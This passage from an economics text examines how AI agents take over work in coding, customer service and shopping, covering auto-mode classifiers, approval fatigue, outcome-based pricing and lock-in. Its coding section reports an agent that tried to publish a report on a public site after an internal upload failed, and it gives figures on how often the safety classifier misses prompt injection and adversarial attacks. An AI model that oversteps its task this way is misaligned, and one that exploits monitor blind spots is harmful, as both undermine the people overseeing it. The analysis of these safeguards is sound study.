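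Li and colleagues estimated these costs for 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting baggage, using a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work. If each firm has to build its own system, automation is worth the cost for only 10.8 percent of the labour cost that computer vision could technically replace, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The extent of automation also depends on how difficult the task is. When firms in the same industry share a system, automation takes over about 24 percent of airport security screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation. For zoologists, who may have to tell apart more than 250 kinds of animal, the figure is about 6 percent, all of it through partial automation.

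Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run. Their figures support this mainly when each firm builds its own system. When one system serves the whole economy, its development cost is spread so widely that full automation becomes cheapest for work that makes up 95.8 percent of the same labour cost. Companies that sell one general model to millions of customers are closer to this case, so the rising cost of accuracy alone may not keep people involved for long.

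These results are limited to computer vision, and "full automation" means automating only the visual part of a task, so even in the shared case the automated work amounts to less than 4 percent of all US labour costs. The model assumes that a system as accurate as the worker can replace the worker, with no separate cost for verification or for harm from the remaining errors. It also omits the cost of protecting against dependence, which is likely to be greatest in the shared case, where full automation looks cheapest but everyone relies on the same supplier.

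## Coding agents and the disappearing approval prompt

Programming was the first kind of work in which people let AI act on a large scale, and the move from advice to action took about five years. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) divides the tools into three generations. From 2021, products such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines of code, and the programmer accepted or ignored them. From 2023, chatbots could discuss a design or a fault, but the programmer still had to copy the answer into the project, run it and report any error. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, edit files and run tests themselves, and try again when the tests fail. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites surveys by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31 percent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent did in April 2026, though the second survey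 was smaller.

Like advisory AI, the early agents left the decision to act with a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative in March 2026, described this default as safe but acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Each approval prompt was an unusually limited check, because the agent had already chosen the step and was ready to perform it, and the person only gave permission.

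### The change of default

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on its individual and team plans would start by default in "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocks actions it judges to be irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and allows the rest. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

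In late October, Anthropic extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps on these plans. By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code started in auto mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, unless a setting overrode this.

In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. A person has the most reason to check just before the first step that nobody can undo. Auto mode follows the same logic, but software now decides which steps those are. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

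### What users did with the prompts

Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the prompts for single actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex. The rate is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are more telling. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had given standing permission for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

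Security researchers call the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to requests the more often they appear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. It showed a command but not what the command would do to the files, and a short instruction to run a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

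Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because they use agents more, so warnings alone seem unlikely to restore attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since users may be approving out of fatigue rather than contentment.

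### Approving less and interrupting more

Many users had been moving away from approval prompts well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns (the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop) to about 9 percent.

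Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so part of the rise in interruptions would follow from automatic approval even if nobody watched more closely. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even the experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run uninterrupted.

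Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions help keep a job on course but offer little protection against a destructive command, which may finish before anyone has read it.

The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Apparently habit and product design limited use, as well as the models' ability, and a supplier can change product design quickly.

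Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the decisions in each session and attributed about 70 percent of the planning decisions to the user, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction set off around ten actions on average, with about five for novices and about twelve for experts. Prompts to approve single actions therefore interrupted users over decisions they had chosen to hand over, and interrupted experts most often.

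### Testing people against the classifier

To compare human approval with auto mode, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

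The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how many commands each caught that the other missed, so we can calculate how many both caught and how many both missed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

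The second column helps in deciding whether a person should also review commands as a safeguard in addition to the classifier. Testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. That 5 percent is only six commands, but it suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

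Testers also paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts, and so make up a larger share of the testers who reach 50.

The experiment cannot show how well people protect their own code. A tester in an artificial project has nothing to lose, while a developer with a customer database at stake may read more carefully and may know the project well enough to notice a command that does not belong there. On the other hand, people usually take more care when someone is evaluating them than when they are working alone. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas in real work the danger often depends on context. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine cleanup or may destroy files that someone needs.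 The 89 percent is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100. Anthropic's announcement gives no such rate for this test. It mentions that about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, contained a block, but does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users had picked their own mode. And because these are shares of flagged sessions only, the comparison could mislead if sessions in one mode are flagged more often.

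Some support comes from outside the company, in an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues cite. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that users wrote in advance did worse than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model, so asking people to set limits beforehand is not an easy replacement for approval prompts.

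Besides accidents, agents face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 such scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09 percent without the classifier, so nearly all of that resistance comes from the models themselves. A second outside tester, Apollo Research, used artificial attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

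The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approvals but noted that it would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He asked for more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He preferred to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm, a precaution that does not depend on a person or a machine recognising a bad command in time.

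### What a caught command costs

How useful the prompts were depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose that reading and answering a prompt takes ten seconds and that one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A user then spends about 28 hours on prompts for each dangerous command that appears. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the user spends about 204 hours (28 / 0.136) for each dangerous command caught, and misses about six others in that time.

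| Who checks | Dangerous commands caught | Attention per command caught |
|---|---|---|
| A person early in a session | 17% | 163 hours |
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 204 hours |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 556 hours |
| A person as a second check on every command, counting only what auto mode missed | 0.6% | 4,875 hours |

On these assumptions, the prompts are worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do damage worth more than 204 hours of work. Losing an afternoon's edits would fall far short of that, but losing a company's customer records could exceed it many times over. In work where one command in 500 was dangerous, the time spent on prompts per dangerous command caught would drop to about 10 hours, which fits Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing actions that affect important live systems. These figures exclude the time the agent spends waiting for an absent user,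 which for long tasks may exceed the time spent on prompts.

### Why this friction gave way

No law, insurer or professional body required the approval prompt, so the user and the supplier could agree to drop it. A careless approval can hurt an employer or its customers as well as the user, and organisations with more to lose got more say. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for its enterprise customers and promised to notify their administrators before changing the default.

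Approval prompts were also frequent. Answering one takes almost no effort, but Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Checks that frequent also rule out the savings described in the chaining model. Removing the prompts was cheap. Anthropic changed a default and, on the plans concerned, stopped charging for the small cost of running the classifier.

Most frictions with these features would have come under pressure anyway, but the approval prompt was hard to defend because it was a weak safeguard. In terms of the hand-over inequality, dropping the prompts cut the cost of verification. On Anthropic's figures, it also reduced the residual loss, because the replacement caught more than the prompts did.

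Users, however, became more dependent on the company that supplies the agent. That company now also supplies the check on the agent, and it gains when customers let the agent run for longer. Users can no longer compare the classifier's decisions with their own, because they seldom see the actions it allows. Outside testing of the kind Willison asked for partly makes up for this.

In its February study, Anthropic had already urged policymakers not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic supplies agents and so has an obvious interest in that advice, but the later experiment supports it for prompts about single commands. That support doesn't extend to rules that require a check at a few well-chosen points.

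### Why plans and finished work kept their reviewers

A plan is short and comes before the work, and a session has few of them. The user can also judge better than any classifier whether a plan is what they wanted. If reading a plan takes five minutes, again an assumption, a 39 percent rejection rate means users spend about 13 minutes reading for each plan they reject. Rejecting a plan usually changes the direction of the work rather than averting a disaster, so the comparison with 204 hours is loose, but it does explain why people keep reading plans.

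People can reject many of an agent's plans and still not judge them independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) gave 50 analysts a coding agent and a realistic statistical problem. At four points the analysis could reasonably go either of two ways, and a coin flip decided which way the agent would lean. The analysts followed the agent's lean 86 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Asked later to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Agreeing with the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible. But where a decision rests on judgement, a person can approve a plan with full attention and still leave most of the thinking to the AI.

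Unlike an approval prompt, a review of finished code covers a whole run of steps. Automated tests do part of the checking, and developers can discard a bad change before it reaches users. Review is also less private than the approval prompt. Developers normally submit changes as a pull request, a package of edits that colleagues examine before merging it into the shared project, and those colleagues will have to work with the merged code. Several companies that adopted auto mode kept this stage. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

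Fewer interruptions mean more code to review. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. Because the mode was not randomly assigned, keener developers may have adopted it first, and it may have caused less of the increase. Pull requests also don't measure value. Farrag cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which AI use was associated with 98 percent more merged pull requests and 91 percent more review time, but no improvement in the organisations' overall delivery. Results from early controlled trials ranged from a 56 percent speedup with GitHub Copilot to a 19 percent slowdown in a 2025 trial by the research group METR, whose 16 experienced developers had expected to be faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's agents, but the extra review they created remains.

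*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge when the description did not match the code, and 16.0 hours otherwise. The difference held after the researchers controlled for the size and type of the change, although the mismatched group was small. Much of the extra time is probably a hand-off cost, since the reviewer cannot rely on the agent's summary.

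Under this load, teams have begun to ration review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests with no review. These projects merged 69 percent of agents' test changes unreviewed, 41 percent of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For human work, the share ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. The pattern suggests that people save their attention for the changes that seem riskiest, which is a more sensible response to overload than approving everything. It also shows that teams can review less finished work without giving up review altogether.

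The approval prompt was supposed to catch harmful actions that code review misses. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can delete data or expose a password while writing good code, and the code will show no sign of it. When they asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, the answers included reliability, but more than half of the responses called for agents that work within fixed bounds, let people see what they are doing, or let people undo what they have done.

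## Customer service agents paid by the resolved case

Developers usually choose their own coding agents and deal with the results themselves, but companies choose service agents for customers who have no say in the decision. Some suppliers now charge for each case their AI resolves instead of for each employee who uses the software, so the contract has to define a resolved case.

### Suggestions shown to support staff

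AI was first used in this work to advise staff. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a large American software company whose support staff, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The company gave staff a tool built on one of OpenAI's GPT models and tuned on past chats, with those of the top performers marked. The tool suggested replies and links to internal documents. Staff could use, edit or ignore these suggestions, which customers did not see.

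Training places were scarce, so staff got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared the change in each person's results with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it. Staff who received the tool were already resolving more chats per hour, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Across 3 million chats and 5,172 staff, access to the tool raised problems resolved per hour by 15 percent. Less skilled and less experienced staff gained about 30 percent, and staff who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as those who had more than six months' experience but no tool. The most skilled staff became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI help can disrupt how the best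 performers work.

When the tool was down, staff who had used it were still more productive than before they had it. They had learned from its suggestions, so some of the knowledge stayed with the company's staff. But even the best staff followed the suggestions more closely over time, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the AI will have fewer original answers to learn from.

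The gain was modest partly because a person still had to run every conversation and perform every step. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, human advisers stay in charge while AI carries out steps for them. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), issuing a discount code once took an adviser about 15 screens and 10 minutes, and now starts with a typed request. The 64 percent reduction is a company's figure for its own tools, so it is weaker evidence than the 15 percent gain, but it suggests that advisers had spent much of their time operating software rather than deciding what to write.

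### Klarna's assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later lender, launched a customer service assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that handled refunds, returns and cancellations as well as questions. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's first claims that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The company also said that conversations took 2 minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent. It expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million.

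Comparisons like these make an assistant look better than it is when it gets the easy cases. Julie Geller, an analyst quoted by CX Dive (2025), said that Klarna's AI was handling the frequent, simple requests, and that customer satisfaction tends to hold steady when a company automates the right part of the work.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting service staff again and promised that customers would always be able to speak to a person, CX Dive reported. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later admitted in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that the company had "over indexed" on cutting costs. But its AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries in May 2025, the same share as at its launch. By November Siemiatkowski was claiming that it did the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent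 can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

Klarna made a bigger change in how it employed the people who handled the rest. It had been using a few thousand agents supplied by outside contractors. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a test in which people worked remotely for Klarna in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" setup, which the company hoped would eventually replace those contractors. Transaction-cost economics offers a reason for this. Once AI takes the routine cases, the ones left for people are unusual, and an outsourcing contract written for routine work covers them badly. But Siemiatkowski's own explanation was about the brand, and staff who log in when they like don't fit Williamson's idea of hierarchy well.

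Klarna's accounts show a less dramatic change than its announcements. Fintech Takes reports that spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023, before the assistant existed, and then to $203 million in 2024. Spending has since risen. It was $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2025), and $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026). The business was also growing, and Klarna put its service cost per transaction at 32 cents in early 2023 and 19 cents in early 2025. Dividing the latest quarter's spending by the 3.8 million transactions a day it now reports gives about 17 cents.

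The $60 million looks like a saving against what Klarna would have spent on people as it grew, which outsiders cannot check. Klarna's headcount has fallen 49 percent since 2022, which the company credits partly to AI, but this does not confirm the saving because many of its service staff worked for contractors.

### The cost of one case

The example below compares three ways of handling a case. The figures are invented, except for the 15 percent productivity gain and the fee of 99 cents per resolved case, which is what one agent on the market charges.

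A person working alone costs $6 per routine question and $12 per disputed charge. With AI suggestions, the same person handles 15 percent more cases, and the tool costs 20 cents a case. If the AI handles cases itself, it passes 30 percent of routine questions and 60 percent of disputes to a person, and each of these costs the normal amount plus $1 for the hand-off. Among the cases it closes, the AI gets 4 percent of routine questions and 10 percent of disputes wrong, beyond the mistakes a person would make. Each mistake costs $25 for a routine question and $100 for a dispute, in repeat contacts, compensation and lost business.

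| Average cost per case | Routine question | Disputed charge |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| Person with AI suggestions | $5.42 | $10.63 |
| AI settles the case or passes it on | $3.49 | $12.20 |
| – fee for closed cases | $0.69 | $0.40 |
| – cases passed to a person | $2.10 | $7.80 |
| – mistakes in closed cases | $0.70 | $4.00 |

For routine questions, the AI should settle the case itself. This would remain cheaper than having it give advice until it had to hand off about 68 percent of cases, or until about 15 percent of the cases it closed were settled incorrectly. For disputes, advice is cheapest, and letting the AI settle cases costs more than having no AI.

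Halving the supplier's fee would save 35 cents on a routine question, while cutting the share passed to people from 30 to 20 percent would save 50 cents. A company choosing between agents should therefore care more about what happens to the cases an agent fails to settle, or settles wrongly, than about the fee.

### What the supplier is paid for

The software company Intercom set a price of 99 cents for each case resolved by its agent, Fin. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21, so it began by losing money on each one. Fin later became profitable. They also cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier. In November 2026, Zendesk, one of the largest sellers of customer service software, announced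 pricing plans without the usual fee for each employee using the software.

A supplier paid per employee loses revenue when its AI lets a customer employ fewer people. Charging per resolution removes this conflict of interest, because the supplier earns more as its AI resolves more cases. It also gives the supplier a strong reason to cut its own costs. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes how Intercom moved a single summarising task, on which it had been spending $250,000 a month with GPT, to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family that Intercom had tuned itself. While the price per resolution stays fixed, the supplier keeps such savings, so it may also be tempted to use a cheaper model that is slightly worse in ways the buyer won't notice.

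A more serious problem arises when the AI has an answer to a routine question but may be wrong. In the example above, closing the case wrongly costs $25 and passing it on costs $7. The fee only moves money from one company to the other, so the two companies together do better by closing the case when the chance of error is below 28 percent. But the supplier earns 99 cents for closing the case and nothing for passing it on, so it gains by closing it however doubtful the answer is.

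Refunding the fee for wrong answers doesn't solve this, because the supplier still earns something whenever a doubtful answer turns out to be right. To make the supplier stop at 28 percent, the contract would have to add a penalty of about $2.55 for each wrong answer, or about $6.08 if the buyer discovers only half of them. These penalties are much smaller than the $25 of harm because the supplier gains so little from any one case, but they depend on the buyer finding the mistakes.

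Sellers can also choose a definition of "resolved" that suits them. A strict one requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved. A looser one also includes anyone who leaves without asking for more help, and Intercom has counted both as resolutions for Fin. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 400 confirm, 300 leave silently and 300 ask for a person. At $0.99 per resolution, the buyer pays $396 under the strict definition, for a resolution rate of 40 percent, and $693 under the looser one, for a rate of 70 percent. If a third of the silent customers gave up, $99 of that $693 paid for failures, and each real resolution cost $1.16.

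Other contract terms can also affect the figure. The contract may treat a customer who comes back after three days, or who telephones instead, as a new case. It may count two questions in one chat as two resolutions. An AI agent will also have a better rate if it makes the option to speak to a human hard to find, although 84 percent of consumers in a Zendesk survey said human help should always be available.

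Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, notes that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot each define the outcome they charge for differently, which makes their prices hard to compare. Zendesk itself evaluates whether each outcome is good and complete enough to bill, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026). A seller may do this well, and it risks losing the contract if it is dishonest, but a buyer that wants independent evidence still has to read a sample of closed cases, including those where the customer went silent. That is some of the verification that paying by result seemed to make unnecessary.

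### The cost of leaving

The threat of losing the contract works only if the buyer can leave. A new service agent needs little that is specific to one company, but after a year of use it may depend on help articles rewritten to suit it, instructions about who gets a refund, connections to the billing and order systems, and a long history of conversations showing which answers worked. These are specific assets in Williamson's sense. The buyer may be able to export the conversations, but the settings and any tuning based on those conversations may work only with the old supplier's system.

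Suppose a company has 50,000 routine cases a month and its AI closes 70 percent of them. Moving to a rival would cost $150,000 for new connections and testing. For the first three months the new agent would close only 60 percent, which would send another 5,000 cases a month to people at about $5 extra each, or $75,000 in all. Spread over the 840,000 cases that the AI would close in a two-year contract, the total comes to about 27 cents a case. The present supplier could raise its price from 99 cents to about $1.26 before it became worthwhile to leave for a rival charging 99 cents. (These figures are also invented.)

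The calculation assumes that the company still has enough people to take the extra cases. If it has let them go, changing supplier is slower and riskier, and its threat to leave is less credible. An advisory system weakens the company's position less, because its users keep handling cases and, in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, kept some of what they had learned. Klarna's decision to keep people available may therefore give it some protection against its suppliers, though it gave other reasons for the decision.

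Building the agent in-house avoids dependence on a seller of finished agents, but it saves money only if the company handles many cases. If a team costs $1.2 million a year and each case costs 20 cents to run, building is cheaper than paying 99 cents per closed case only above about 1.5 million closed cases a year. The company in the example closes 420,000. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, argue that building has rarely been competitive for buyers of specialised AI, because a specialist can spread the fixed costs over many customers.

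Klarna, with over 120 million users, can justify developing more of its own software. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski favoured building up knowledge inside the company before committing to outside suppliers. Klarna also replaced Salesforce software with data tools it built using AI. That saved about $2 million, which Siemiatkowski told Reuters was insignificant to investors. But the service assistant launched on OpenAI's models, so Klarna was still buying the component that is most expensive to develop.

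### Easier to assemble, harder to leave

Some argue that lock-in of this kind will soon disappear. Companies used to buy complete packages because connecting separate products was expensive. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that a general-purpose agent can now do much of this work, including finding the right tools, translating between data formats and handling errors. Zendesk's new Bridge product lets companies connect outside AI agents to its service platform. On an earnings call, Klarna (2025) went further and predicted that AI agents would end lock-in by moving customers' data and preferences between providers. Klarna was talking about consumers and their banks, and it has a stake in the prediction. A year later, it announced an assistant that shops for its users and handles their returns (Klarna, *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen*, 2026).

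Hydari and Muzaffar doubt that easier connections remove the supplier's power to choose and replace the tools behind its agent. Even if the contract forbids training on the buyer's data, the supplier can see where the process breaks down and which answers customers accept. A rival joining later has none of this experience. The owner of the records can also restrict which outside agents connect, and this power matters even more in shopping.

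Intercom's change of model supports both sides. It shows that a company can replace a component from a leading AI developer when the task is narrow and the output is easy to check. But Intercom made the replacement, not the businesses that use Fin. The lower cost of assembling components helped the firm that already controlled the whole service, and its customers gain only if competition makes Intercom pass on the savings.

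Hydari and Muzaffar argue that responsibility is harder to move than software, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a simple example. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to another page of the site, which said that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

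Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one page of the site more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

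The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. An agent that can pay refunds would make the same mistake more quickly, by sending the money. If it wrongly refused a refund, the customer would still have a claim against the company. The company could try to recover its loss from the supplier, but a supplier that earns 99 cents a case will charge more to accept that risk. If one resolution in 1,000 led to a $500 claim, covering those claims would add 50 cents to the price of every resolution.

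A company that expects to be held responsible for the agent's mistakes has good reason to keep the refund rules, the transcripts and a set of past cases with known correct answers in its own systems. If a customer complains, the company can check what the agent said. It can also test a competing vendor's agent on the same cases before deciding whether to switch, which makes it easier to leave its current vendor.

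## Shopping agents and the platforms that can refuse them

A company that hires a service agent gives it access to the company's own systems, but a shopping agent uses systems that belong to the store, whose owner may object. Amazon has taken one developer of shopping agents to court and blocked another, so a private company can create the friction that limits AI's use in shopping.

### A purchase in six steps

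| Step | What a hand-off costs here |
|---|---|
| Forming a preference | The buyer has to put tastes into words, including some they notice only when they see a product |
| Searching | A short description is enough, but anything missing from it may mean another search |
| Comparing | The buyer has to read the AI's findings and wonder what it left out |
| Choosing | The buyer repeats part of the comparison or accepts the AI's choice unseen |
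| Authorising payment | The buyer finds the product again on the seller's site, logs in, enters an address and card, and passes the bank's check |
| Returning goods | Someone has to find the order, explain the fault and book a collection, and the buyer still packs the box |

Suppose, using invented figures, that choosing a kettle takes 30 minutes by hand or 3 minutes with an AI, and that paying takes another 4. Handing over the search saves 27 minutes, while handing over the payment too saves at most 4 more. If checking the order takes 1 minute, and one order in 20 is wrong and takes 40 minutes to return (an average of 2 minutes per order), only 1 of those 4 minutes is left. The gain is even smaller if the store already has the buyer's address and card. It is larger for a grocery order of 30 items, or for a purchase that waits for a price drop, which a person would have to keep checking for.

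### What shoppers want from an agent

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) treats demand for agents as derived demand, meaning that people want an agent only for the result it brings. They will use one if it decides better than they would, or if it decides about as well or somewhat worse but with much less effort. The title refers to Coase because Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could find prices, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost, which would shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. Shahidi and Horton also worked on the chaining model, and their coauthor Andrey Fradkin works for Amazon.

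They expect AI agents to spread first where people already pay human agents or rely on big matching platforms, as in housing, hiring and investment. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many options, and most people deal with professionals who have far more practice.

People also delegate less when their preferences are hard to state. Selling a house is much easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the light and dozens of other things. Delegation can fail because the buyer cannot say everything that matters or because the agent misreads what the buyer says, and small errors add up when there are many attributes. In a theoretical model by the economist Annie Liang, meeting two people in person beats searching an unlimited number of AI stand-ins when personality has enough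 dimensions.

David Rothschild, an economist who discussed the chapter, objected that researchers often compare agents with an all-knowing standard instead of with the people they would replace. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* points out that when an agent fails to guess what a shopper wants, the shopper may not know either. Rothschild also thought the chapter gave too little weight to the difference between helping with a purchase and completing it, since a misunderstanding matters much more once the agent can commit money. He added that the chapter concentrates on high-stakes markets, but that once businesses rebuild their workflows around agents, gains may also come from small, frequent transactions that are not worth a person's attention.

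The economics blog Knowledge Problem accepts that agents will lower the costs of searching and bargaining, but argues that the costs of specifying what one wants, monitoring the agent and settling who is liable will then become the limiting factor. People often discover their preferences by seeing a result they dislike. A shopper may have to return three coats before the agent finds the right one, so the *r* in the hand-over inequality should be higher for coats than for printer ink.

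### Agents that shoppers bring and agents that stores supply

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents by who controls them. A "bring-your-own" agent carries the user's instructions and data from one store to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent belongs to the platform where the transaction happens, like the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Either kind can be a generalist or specialise in a field such as travel or tax.

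The shopper's own agent can compare stores and has less reason to favour any of them, but it may have poorer data, and a store can slow it down or block it. The store's agent needs no setup and has access to stock levels, past orders and delivery times. But it may favour the store's preferred products, and it leaves out what other stores sell. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* reported that Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, would answer queries in the main search bar by default, replacing an assistant that users had to open themselves.

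Most outside agents use a website as a person would, by reading pages and clicking buttons. Rothschild considers this unsustainable because stores have good reason to resist it. He expects shoppers' agents to deal directly with sellers' agents instead, through connections built for the purpose. Those connections require the seller's consent, which Amazon has so far refused to give the agents in the two disputes below.

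### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional Assistant can carry out tasks on websites, including buying things on Amazon. The browser runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

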